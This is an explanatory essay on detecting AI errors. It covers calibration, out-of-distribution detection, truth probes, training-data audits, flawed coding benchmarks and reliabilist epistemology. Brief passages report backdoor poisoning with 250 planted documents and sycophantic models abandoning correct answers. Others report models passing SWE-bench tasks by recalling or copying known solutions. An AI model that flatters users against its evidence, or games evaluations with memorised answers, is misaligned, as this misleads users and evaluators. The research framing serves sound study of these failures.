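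Related theorems imply that Bayesians, who update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, must be certain that evidence will eventually lead them to the truth on many questions. In 2013 the philosopher Gordon Belot argued that this certainty is a built-in form of overconfidence. He considers an open-minded Bayesian who is trying to learn whether an endless string of zeros and ones eventually becomes all zeros. After any finite record, one continuation would raise her confidence above 50% and another would lower it below 50%. Alternating such continuations produces strings on which her opinion swings back and forth forever. The strings on which she fails to settle on the truth are typical in a topological sense, yet she must give them a total probability of zero.

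Jessi Cisewski and colleagues replied in 2018 that this standard is unreasonable. In the topological sense, the share of heads in a typical series of coin tosses never settles to a long-run frequency. Requiring probabilities to respect this kind of typicality would therefore force people into extreme opinions about frequencies. Adam Elga had replied in 2016 that the certainty depends on countable additivity, an axiom for adding the probabilities of infinitely many alternatives. A Bayesian who accepts the axiom only for finitely many alternatives can admit a chance of failure.

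These replies answer the charge that the forecaster is irrational, but they don't give anyone else a reason to trust its certainty. Two forecasters who satisfy the theorem's conditions must be equally certain of their own calibration, even if one is badly wrong about the weather.

### Calibration without knowledge

Oakes's argument assumes that past weather fully determines the forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes, with probability approaching 1. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method and all past forecasts chooses the weather, as long as the opponent chooses each day's weather before seeing that day's random draw.

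In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. For each one, she keeps a tally of how many more rainy days there have been than the forecasts implied. Suppose it has rained on six of ten days with a 40% forecast, which is two too many, and on three of ten days with a 50% forecast, which is two too few. She tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%. Rain will worsen the 40% tally if she forecasts 40%, but improve the 50% tally if she forecasts 50%. A dry day will do the opposite, so the opponent gains little by choosing either rain or dry weather.

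She can always find two neighbouring forecasts like these, or one with a tally of zero, because it can't rain too seldom after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%. If the two tallies differ in size, she chooses the forecast with the smaller tally more often. In the long run her forecasts match the frequencies to within about one step, and smaller steps reduce the remaining error.

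The method uses no knowledge of the weather. It would work equally well on share prices or on outcomes chosen by an adversary, so a long calibrated record doesn't show that a forecaster understands anything. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests of a single forecaster based on a finite record. If anyone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass such a test, whatever those probabilities were, then a forecaster who doesn't know them can almost certainly pass it too by randomising their forecasts.

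Comparing forecasters is more informative than evaluating one alone. If wet and dry days alternate, someone who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who knows the pattern scores 0. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that a test can identify which of two forecasters knows the true probabilities if their forecasts differ enough. When there is only one forecaster, low resolution may be due to ignorance or to weather that nobody could predict.

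Foster and Vohra's forecaster also has to learn what happened each day. If someone falsified the weather reports, her forecasts would become calibrated to the false reports.

### Uses of calibrated confidence

Calibrated confidence helps people decide what to do with an answer. Suppose a reliable check costs £1 and an undetected error costs £10. Checking is worthwhile when confidence is below 90%, because the expected loss from an unchecked answer is then more than £1. If a model's confidence is 95% but it is right only 85% of the time, its user will skip the checks and lose, on average, 50p more per answer than if they had checked. When forecasts are calibrated for the cases at hand, someone who knows only the forecast can't do better than to treat it as the true probability.

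Calibration is most valuable when a model's confidence also separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Two calibrated models might each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, with the first giving 98% confidence to 800 answers and 58% to the other 200, and the second giving 90% to everything. A person with time to check 200 answers would find 84 of the first model's 100 errors by checking its least confident answers, but only about 20 of the second's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that confidence matters even more when programs act on a model's output without human review, since an overconfident mistake at one step carries into the next.

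A calibration check with trusted labels can also help detect when a model no longer suits its environment. If only 60 of 100 answers given with 80% confidence are right, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a calibrated model would do that badly in fewer than one in 100,000 such samples.

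## Detecting errors with evidence from outside the system

Checking a model against 100 trusted answers can reveal that it no longer suits its environment, but someone has to obtain those answers. Some methods, such as semantic entropy, avoid this work by using only the model and its inputs. Others also use labelled facts, the training data, or new measurements of the world. In general, the less a method depends on the suspect system and its data, the more kinds of error it can find.

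### Unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input on how typical it looks and flags those that score below a threshold. One common score is the model's confidence in its most probable class. Another measures how far the network's internal features for the input are from those of the training examples. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 image classifiers at this threshold in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Detectors that used scores based on the model's class predictions missed more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 scans, 100 of them from an unfamiliar machine. A detector with this performance would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 and raise 495 false alarms among the other 9,900.

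A classifier learns only the features that help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had not learned the features that separate dogs from cats. Low confidence is also an imperfect sign of unfamiliarity. An ordinary photograph that contains several objects may fit several labels, so a good classifier should have low confidence in any one of them.

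Larger models trained on more data do better, but the problem remained even in a network trained on internet-scale data. Developers can also train a model to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images altered in ways that don't change the correct label, such as by adding noise.

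Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect errors, because a model may correctly classify a scan from a new machine and may confidently repeat a myth in answer to a familiar question. At the new hospital in the X-ray example, every combination of shadow and lettering had also occurred in training, so a detector that scores images one at a time would flag nothing. Comparing whole batches would show that the shadow and lettering now conflict in 50% of cases instead of 23%. A sample of 100 images would be enough to reveal this change, but it wouldn't show whether the model's accuracy had changed.

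### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to estimate a model's accuracy in a new setting from its confidence. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 labelled images from its original setting. The developer finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of these images fall below, say 70%. If 250 of 1,000 unlabelled images from the new setting fall below 70%, the estimate is 250 errors, or 75% accuracy. The method requires the number of images below the threshold to stay equal to the number of errors, but they need not be the same images.

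In most tests, the estimates were off by less than five percentage points on average. For one set of natural changes to photographs, the average error was 0.8 points, compared with 6.0 for an estimate based on the model's mean confidence. The method did worse when familiar classes contained new subtypes, such as when a model that learned "dog" from some breeds is tested on others. Its average error then ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, still below the 21.6 to 29.9 points for mean confidence.

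Garg and colleagues also proved that no such method can work for every shift. Labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one determine a model's accuracy only if a further assumption fixes how the labels in the new setting depend on the inputs. In the X-ray example, the unlabelled images at the new hospital are the same whether the predictor's accuracy is 90.7% or 50%, so any estimate based on them must be wrong by at least 20 points in one of the two cases.

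They give a simple case in which the method does work. A model relies on a shortcut and on a sound feature that always points to the right label, though sometimes weakly. The two features then conflict in every low-confidence case. If conflicts become twice as common, both the errors and the low-confidence cases double, so their numbers stay equal. This requires the sound feature to be as strong in the new setting as in the old one. If strong signs of the right label become rarer, the method overestimates accuracy.

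### Probes trained on known facts

Developers train a supervised truth probe on a model's activations for statements that people have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France". These labels are outside evidence, which contrast-consistent search does not use.

Such a probe can show when a model's answer differs from what the model represents internally. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a model that answered truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others. Probes on the model's middle layers usually indicated the correct answer even in the untruthful contexts. But a probe trained only on contexts where a model answers truthfully might learn to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same in those contexts.

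No probe of this kind can expose an error in what the model represents. If a model has learned that a painter born in Nice was born in Lyon, it will output "Lyon" and represent "Lyon" as true, so the probe finds no gap between the two. Slocum and colleagues' probes likewise classified most of their implanted falsehoods as true. The probe's training labels are correct, but they concern other statements, so the probe learns only how this model represents what it has learned as fact.

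Results on unfamiliar data are mixed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including logical truths and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. But the AUC fell to about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandoned its original answer to a science question because a user who claimed expertise preferred another.

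A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including sycophantic answers, did well on all of them, so the information was available, but a developer needs labelled examples of sycophancy to find it. Ying and colleagues count these changed answers as lies, but the model may have changed its belief in some cases, since an expert's opinion is evidence. In those cases, a probe that classified the new answer as the model's belief would have been correct.

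Probes can also fail on harder claims. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes were near-perfect on single facts about cities. But a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained directly on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was partly present in the model's activations. Probes on some early layers had an AUC near zero on sentences containing "not", so they systematically rated true negated sentences below false ones. They had learned something closer to whether a city and a country belong together than to whether the sentence was true.

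In these cases, a probe failed to transfer to new statements. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead retrained their probes on each altered version of the statements. In one model, the AUC was at least 0.96 on simple, unaltered statements, but it fell when the researchers added typos, used an unusual word order or translated the statements. Performance fell in all the model families they tested, even on questions the model had answered correctly. Better probe training may therefore not be enough, because the model's representation of truth seems to depend on wording.

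Two papers reach opposite conclusions about whether probes trained on one task work on others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they failed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts did better on a broad examination than probes trained on the examination itself. Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. A model may have some internal directions that track truth in general and others that track it in only one area, and a probe trained on one task may pick up a mixture. Ying and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters, as did Haller and colleagues, while Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion. The results of all three groups are therefore weaker evidence about the largest current systems.

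### Auditing the training data

Someone with access to the training data can look for the cause of an error directly. The simplest audit is to check where each example came from and who labelled it. In the COVID-19 collections, a table of diagnoses by source would have shown at once that the diagnosis could be predicted from the source.

Reading a random sample of documents is a poor way to find deliberate poisoning. In the backdoor experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model trained on 260 billion tokens. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were about 155 million of them, and an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. Provenance records could help if the planted documents came from one source, since the auditor could then examine or remove them together.

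Wrong labels are easier to find if they are scattered. A typical detector trains several models on different parts of the data. An example's trust score is the average probability that the models trained without it assign to its label. If an ordinary newsletter labeled "spam" scores 2%, someone should check the label.

Labels are usually right, so even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 2% of the right ones. It flags 1,600 wrong labels and 1,960 right ones, so only 45% of its alarms are correct. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found a similar rate when they used such a method on popular test sets in 2021. Human reviewers confirmed that about half of the flagged labels were wrong.

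False alarms do the most damage when they fall on rare cases. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives an artificial example in which one class makes up 10% of the data and each class contains five wrong labels. The ten examples to which an ordinary detector gave the lowest trust scores all came from the smaller class, because the model had low confidence on that class in general. Deleting them would have removed correct examples that the model needed and left the errors in the larger class.

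The researchers corrected this by calibrating the models before computing the trust scores. They tested the method on 19 datasets by deleting the flagged examples, training a new model on the rest, and measuring its loss on correctly labelled test data. Calibration significantly improved the results. The test measures whether the cleaned data are more useful, but it doesn't measure what share of the wrong labels the detector found.

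This kind of audit misses errors that follow a consistent pattern. If annotators wrongly mark every message from a certain bank as spam, the models learn to predict that label, and the wrong labels get high trust scores. If they mark 95 of 100 such messages as spam and the other five correctly, the detector will flag the five correct labels.

Auditors use influence methods to look for the training examples that produced a suspicious answer. The direct way is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Retraining a large model for every example would take far too much computation, so researchers estimate the effect from how each example changes the model's parameters during training. These estimates are most useful when a few examples are responsible. If 40,000 documents contain the same falsehood, removing any one of them barely changes the answer, so the auditor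 has to test them as a group.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some faults that no efficient inspection can detect.

### Trusted checks

External validation tests a system on cases from the setting where people will use it, with labels that don't depend on the system or its training data. A few such labels can reveal errors that no number of unlabelled inputs could. At the new hospital, the X-ray predictor's mean confidence is 90.7%, but it is right only half the time. If its accuracy matched its confidence, the chance that it would be right about 10 or fewer of 20 random patients would be about four in a million. Trusted diagnoses for 20 patients would therefore probably be enough to reveal the problem.

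A clean result gives a weaker guarantee than people often assume. Suppose a checker examines 300 random answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)^300,

which equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%. At any higher error rate, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. For *n* checks the bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks.

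The bound applies only to the distribution the sample came from. If only 15 of the 300 patients were children, the bound for children is about 18%. The sample gives no bound for another hospital. The rule also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker misses half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

When people act on a system's predictions, accurate labels may not reveal the harm this causes. In the radiotherapy example, the retrained model's forecasts matched the patients' true outcomes because doctors had withheld treatment. A randomised trial would detect the harm by assigning patients at random to care guided by the model or to the old policy. With 1,000 patients in each group, about 400 would survive six months with the model and 500 without it, a difference much too large to be due to chance. With 100 patients in each group, the expected result of 40 against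 50 could easily arise by chance. The trial measures the effect of using the model, which is what the hospital needs to know, but it exposes some patients to the worse policy.

A developer can test a computer program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with the right answer, but this detects errors only on those inputs. A formal mathematical proof can cover every possible input, and a small trusted program checks each step of the proof. However, the proof guarantees only what its theorem states. If the theorem is only that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The theorem must also include the condition that the output contains the same items as the input.

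### Tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of how well language models write software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes hidden tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

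OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark). In one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the fault report didn't mention that name, so correct fixes that used a different one failed. In another, the report described one fault, but the tests checked for three.

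Some models passed flawed tests because they had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention, so a model could solve the stated problem and still fail. GPT-5.2 recalled the setting in its written reasoning from the project's later release notes. OpenAI then questioned models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some problems.

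OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The best public score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and engineers working separately judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

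*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was poorly suited to finding such tasks because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

The scores suggest that some errors helped models pass and others made them fail. If 30% of the tasks were broken and all of those were impossible, no model could have scored above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had taken solutions from the projects' change histories.

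### Combining the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The model and examples of ordinary inputs | Inputs that look unlike the training data | Errors on familiar-looking inputs |
| Accuracy estimation without labels | Labelled data from the old setting, unlabelled data from the new one | A loss of accuracy that also lowers confidence | A changed relation between inputs and labels |
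| Supervised truth probe | The model's activations and labelled statements | A gap between what a model says and what it represents | Falsehoods that the model represents as true |
| Training-data audit | The training data, ideally with its sources | Scattered wrong labels and suspicious sources | Coherent errors and a few well-hidden documents |
| External validation | Trusted labels from the setting of use | Common errors of any kind in that setting | Rare errors, other settings, and harm caused by acting on predictions |
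| Randomised trial | Random assignment and time to observe outcomes | Harm or benefit from using the system | Rare harms and effects that appear later |
| Execution or formal proof | Correct tests or a correct theorem | Failures on the tested inputs, or any departure from the theorem | Anything the tests or theorem leave out |

Methods that take less work can help people decide where to use trusted checks. Suppose a detector flags 10% of a model's answers, and a developer has time for 300 checks. The developer checks 200 random flagged answers and finds 60 errors, a rate of 30%, so errors among flagged answers make up about 3% of all answers. If the developer finds no errors in 100 random unflagged answers, the error rate among unflagged answers is at most about 3%, which adds at most 2.7 percentage points to the overall rate. The model's overall error rate is then probably below about 6%.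 If the developer had used all 300 checks on flagged answers, they would have no evidence about the other 90%, which include any errors the detector cannot recognise.

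## Are a deceived system's outputs justified?

In the X-ray example, doctors at the new hospital could probably discover that the predictor is wrong half the time by comparing its outputs with trusted diagnoses for 20 patients. Until they have those diagnoses, the predictor has an excellent test record and no visible fault. If a doctor then believes a diagnosis because the predictor gave it, philosophers would disagree about whether her belief is justified, for reasons they first worked out by imagining people deceived by a demon.

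### Process reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. This theory, process reliabilism, explains why beliefs based on clear eyesight are justified and beliefs based on guesswork are not. Coherentists judge a belief by its support from other beliefs, whereas reliabilists tie justification directly to truth. Under reliabilism, the believer need not know how the process works.

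The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* gives Goldman's full condition for justified belief. The process that produced the belief must be reliable in the kind of environment where the person formed it, and she must have no other reliable process that would have led her not to hold it.

On this account, the doctor's belief is unjustified because the predictor is right only half the time at her hospital. A doctor at the original hospital, where the predictor is right 95% of the time, could get the same diagnosis for an identical X-ray, believe it for the same reasons, and be justified.

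### The new evil demon problem

Descartes used his deceiving demon to raise doubts about what anyone can know. In 1983, Stewart Cohen and Keith Lehrer used it to ask whether the demon's victim is any less justified in his beliefs than we are, and Cohen developed the argument in 1984.

Graham, in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, describes a modern version of the evil demon case. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki, her psychological duplicate, floats in a vat while a computer feeds her the same experiences. Both believe, for the same reasons, that there is a tree ahead. If Vicki's belief is as justified as Norma's even though an unreliable process produced it, then justification does not require reliability.

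Internalists, who hold that justification depends only on a person's mental states, can argue that if Vicki's beliefs are unjustified, someone should be able to say where her reasoning goes wrong. But she weighs her evidence as carefully as Norma does, and nothing in that evidence suggests a vat. Another victim might ignore his experiences and believe whatever he would like to be true. Both victims are almost always wrong, so if justification depended only on reliability in their environment, their beliefs would be equally justified, although Vicki plainly reasons better. Cohen's explanation is that justification is normative, and that people are not responsible for circumstances they cannot know about. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded in 1999 that reliability has nothing to do with justification.

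### Denying that the victim is justified

Some reliabilists accept that Vicki's beliefs are unjustified. They argue that justification is supposed to be a good way of reaching the truth, and her perception is not. They usually grant that she is rational, and they think internalists confuse rationality with justification.

Reliabilists who take this position need not blame Vicki. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because a manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. The nurse should not have given that drug, but she has an excuse. Vicki has a similar excuse and the wishful thinker has none, so reliabilists can still distinguish the two victims. However, they now use "rational" to express much of what internalists wanted "justified" to express, and part of the dispute is over which property should be called justification.

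In 1988 Goldman tried to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if a reliable process produced it, and weakly justified if the process was unreliable but the believer is blameless. Laurence BonJour objected that Vicki seems at least as justified as Norma, whereas Goldman's distinction makes Norma's beliefs strongly justified and Vicki's only weakly justified. Goldman could reply by calling every blameless belief weakly justified, including Norma's. But a brainwashed person may be blameless too, and Robert Audi points out that Vicki's beliefs have more in their favour than the brainwashed person's.

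Kent Bach and Mylan Engel distinguish between a person being justified and a belief being justified. They argue that Vicki is justified in believing that there is a tree, but that her belief is not justified. Jonathan Kvanvig and Christopher Menzel reply that anyone who is justified in believing something thereby has a justified belief.

### Measuring reliability in a different world

Other reliabilists agree that Vicki's beliefs are justified and look for an environment in which her perception is reliable. In 1986 Goldman chose "normal worlds", the possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He abandoned the idea within two years, partly because of an example of aliens who detect their surroundings by clairvoyance, using waves that exist in their world. Their beliefs seem justified, but clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds. It was also unclear whose general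 beliefs should count. Pollock and Cruz added that these beliefs might be unjustified, for instance if they included a belief in witchcraft.

Measuring reliability in the actual world has the same problem with the aliens. In Ernest Sosa's version, "actual" refers to the speaker's world, so the aliens can correctly call their beliefs justified while we correctly deny it. Graham finds this implausible, along with the result that Vicki would be wrong to call her own perceptual beliefs justified.

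In 2005, Brad Majors and Sarah Sawyer proposed measuring a person's reliability in her home world, the set of environments that gives her thoughts their content. What people mean by "gold", for instance, depends partly on which metal they have dealt with. A victim who had never encountered a tree could not have thoughts about trees, so she would not be Norma's duplicate. Someone who lived normally for 30 years before the deception began could be Norma's duplicate, and her beliefs would stay justified because her perception is reliable in her home world. The proposal gives no clear verdict on a victim deceived from birth, since it is hard to say what she could be reliable about.

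Tyler Burge similarly measures reliability in the normal circumstances that explain how perception came to represent the world. Graham thinks this gives the right verdict on both Vicki and the aliens, but that Burge has not explained why reliability in one environment should justify a belief formed in another. He compares the problem to carrying Scottish banknotes in New Jersey, where they won't buy coffee even though they would in Glasgow. Graham looks for the explanation in the function of perception, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood.

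The obvious counterpart to a home world for a trained model is its training distribution. The X-ray predictor is reliable there, so by analogy its answers would remain justified at the new hospital. This argument does not extend to a language model that repeats a popular myth from its training text, because the myth was the wrong answer even on the training distribution. The home-world reply therefore applies to systems misled by a distribution shift, but not to those trained on false data. Even if the X-ray predictor's answers are justified in this sense, its accuracy elsewhere does not help a patient at the new hospital.

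### Reliability as a disposition

Umut Baysan argued in 2017 that reliabilists don't need to choose a special world. A fragile vase stays fragile even if its owner wraps it so well that it never breaks. In the same way, Vicki's perception could be disposed to produce true beliefs even though the computer always prevents it from doing so.

Madison (2021), in *Reliabilists Should Still Fear the Demon*, argues that reliability is a disposition that depends on what a process would produce across some range of circumstances, not on its track record. If surgery gave a patient a perfect ability to add and she died before using it, she would still have had a reliable ability. A student who guesses every answer in a quiz correctly has a perfect record but no reliable ability.

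Madison then supposes that a demon deceives Vicki's counterparts in every possible world they occupy. Their perception has no disposition to yield truths, because it would not do so in any possible circumstances, just as a vase that could not possibly break would not be fragile. Reliability also depends on the surroundings, since identical brains in different environments can differ in reliability. So even if the vase would still be fragile because of its internal structure, it would not follow that the counterparts' perception is reliable because of theirs.

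Madison's main criticism does not depend on the strange assumption that a demon rules every possible world. Baysan describes a reliable process as one that yields mostly true beliefs "in the right circumstances". If those are circumstances without demons, he is again measuring reliability in selected worlds. Madison adds that if beliefs can be fully justified and always false, it is unclear why anyone who wants the truth should care about justification.

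### The generality problem

Every belief results from a process that people can describe in many ways, and how reliable the process is may depend on the description. Critics of reliabilism call this the generality problem and argue that reliabilists have no principled way to choose a description. Madison divides the problem into questions about which process to assess, over what period, and in which worlds. Suppose the predictor has just diagnosed a patient at the new hospital, and the patient's lung shadow and the lettering point to the same answer.

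| Description of the process and environment | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Following the predictor at the original hospital | 95% |
| Following it at both hospitals, with equal numbers of patients | 72.5% |
| Following it at the new hospital | 50% |
| Following it at the new hospital when the features agree | 80% |
| Following it for this patient on this occasion | 100% or 0% |

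The narrowest description makes a belief justified exactly when it is true, so justification would add nothing to truth. A very broad description includes cases that have little to do with this patient. A doctor's purposes can narrow the choice. The 50% figure is relevant if she sees only the predictor's answer, and the 80% figure is relevant if she can also see that the features agree. Her purposes show which figure is useful to her, but not whether that figure determines whether her belief is justified.

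### Good use of evidence and safe reliance

Much of the dispute is easier to follow if we ask separately whether a system used its evidence well and whether a user may rely on its output. The X-ray predictor made the best possible use of its two features in training, and in that respect it resembles Vicki, but doctors at the new hospital still shouldn't rely on it. A predictor that used only the shadow would have made worse use of the training data but would be the better one to use there.

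The doctor who trusts the predictor also resembles Vicki, since nothing the doctor has seen counts against it. But a hospital can check the predictor against trusted diagnoses, whereas Vicki cannot leave the vat. The doctor, or at least whoever decided to use the predictor without checking it, therefore has a weaker excuse than Vicki.

### Computational reliabilism

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations. Under their account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result that a reliable computational process produced. Unlike Goldman, they also expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, tests of robustness, the record of earlier uses, and expert knowledge. None requires a full understanding of how the program works internally.

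Durán, in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types of reliability indicator:

- Technical robustness covers how developers collect the data and how they design, code and maintain the system.
- Computer-based scientific practice covers how the system implements scientific theories and principles, and how researchers use it and debate its results.
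- The social construction of reliability covers how scientific, academic and public communities come to accept the system and its outputs.

These indicators come in degrees, and their importance depends on the use. No single one guarantees reliability.

Durán's main example is a 2016 neural network that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 730 of the people had convictions or were wanted for crimes. The network's AUC was 0.954. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but AUC measures ranking, not the share of correct answers. When the network's developers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting, which is a close fit to the training examples that fails on new ones.

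Durán argues that this performance does not justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. Revealing which facial features the network used would not help, because it would explain how the network reached its answer without showing that the answer has any scientific value. The test with random labels is also weaker than it looks, because if the two groups of photographs differed in some irrelevant way, shuffling the labels would remove that shortcut just as it would remove a real signal.

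Grote and colleagues object that expert trust and a record of successful use are good evidence only in an "epistemically well-ordered environment", where people already have sound standards for using the model. Machine learning often disrupts such standards. For example, legal scholars and philosophers disagree about how much judges should rely on algorithmic risk scores. Computational reliabilism may therefore depend on the understanding of these models that it is meant to provide.

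A misleading environment makes this objection more serious. Retraining raised the radiotherapy model's AUC, and its forecasts matched outcomes, so doctors could have cited its record in good faith while its use was causing deaths. An indicator is evidence of reliability only if it would probably have looked different for an unreliable system. Durán's manuscript also largely sets truth aside. It describes a reliable system as one that tends to produce outputs with scientific value, for instance by matching accepted results. If the accepted results are wrong, a system could pass this test by repeating them.

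### Including the user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong process, because a person has to interpret a program's output before it becomes a belief, and people interpret outputs differently. Their example is a rescue robot from the German project KIARA, which police could use to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. When its screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while one who knows the robot's limits will be more careful.

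Suppose the robot labels 100 objects as doors, and 80 of them are doors. An operator who believes every label is right 80% of the time. A more experienced operator knows that the robot can mislabel glass panels as doors, so she suspends judgement on 25 of the objects, 18 of which are not doors. Of the 75 labels she believes, 73 are correct, or 97%. The robot performs identically in both cases, but only the experienced operator's way of forming beliefs is highly reliable.

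Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the reliability needed for justification rises with the moral stakes. In their example, a standard one in epistemology, a driver sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and decides to make his deposit on Saturday, when he remembers the bank being open. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, many people would say he knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they would want him to check first. By the same reasoning, a robot that maps radiation needs a higher rate of true beliefs than one used for something less dangerous.

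Not all philosophers accept that stakes affect justification. One could hold that the driver's belief is equally justified in both cases and that only the value of checking has changed. Both views support checking more when errors would do more harm, so the practical advice doesn't depend on which is right.

Most users cannot assess a system's reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the main components, design choices and expected problems. Certifiers would also examine how operators use the system and what training they need. An operator should know, for example, that KIARA's current map is designed for radiation from solid objects and may be misleading in a contaminated laboratory. Certifiers would need trusted checks made where the system is used, in addition to the developer's data.

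### How wide a range of cases should count

A system might be reliable for one kind of case and unreliable overall. Grote and colleagues describe Stefan Buijsman's proposal to measure reliability over a local range of cases similar to the one at hand. The range must be wide enough that the system's success within it is not an accident.

The diagnostic program that does better on adults than on children is only 63.5% reliable in a clinic where most patients are children, but a doctor treating an adult there cares about its 95% accuracy on adults. The range of cases used to judge reliability must still be wide enough. A program that multiplies two numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, but a range containing only that problem is too narrow to make the program reliable.

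Similarity between inputs is not always enough to determine the right range. In the X-ray example, images with the same shadow and lettering can come from either hospital, and the predictor is far more accurate at one than at the other. A range based only on the images would include cases from both hospitals. Choosing the right range requires knowing that the hospital matters, and users of a deceived system often don't know this kind of fact.

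### Robustness as a condition of knowledge

Even a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose a clock stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it when the time is 8:14. She has good reason to believe it is 8:14, but she is right by luck. Vandenburgh (2023) argues in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that a machine learning system can put its users in a similar position. A COVID-19 detector that relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders may often be right, but its answer depends partly on how the patient happened to stand.

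Vandenburgh also compares such systems to purely statistical evidence. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, blaming it for every bus crash may be right most of the time, but its market share has no direct connection to who caused a particular crash. Similarly, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time without using any evidence about the patient. Vandenburgh thinks users should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

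He makes this more precise with the safety condition, which requires that a belief could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in every nearby possible situation where the person holds it. This explains why the predictor's correct diagnoses at the new hospital are not knowledge. The lettering there matches the illness only by chance, so the diagnoses could easily have been wrong.

Vandenburgh uses "trust" to mean treating an output as sufficient for belief. A doctor who treats the output as one piece of evidence among several may not need it to meet as strict a standard, provided she knows roughly how strong that evidence is. The safety condition also doesn't specify which situations count as nearby, and reliabilists face a similar choice about which environments count. Grote and colleagues also ask how far such conditions fit the best practices of statistical science.

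### Why reliability may not be enough

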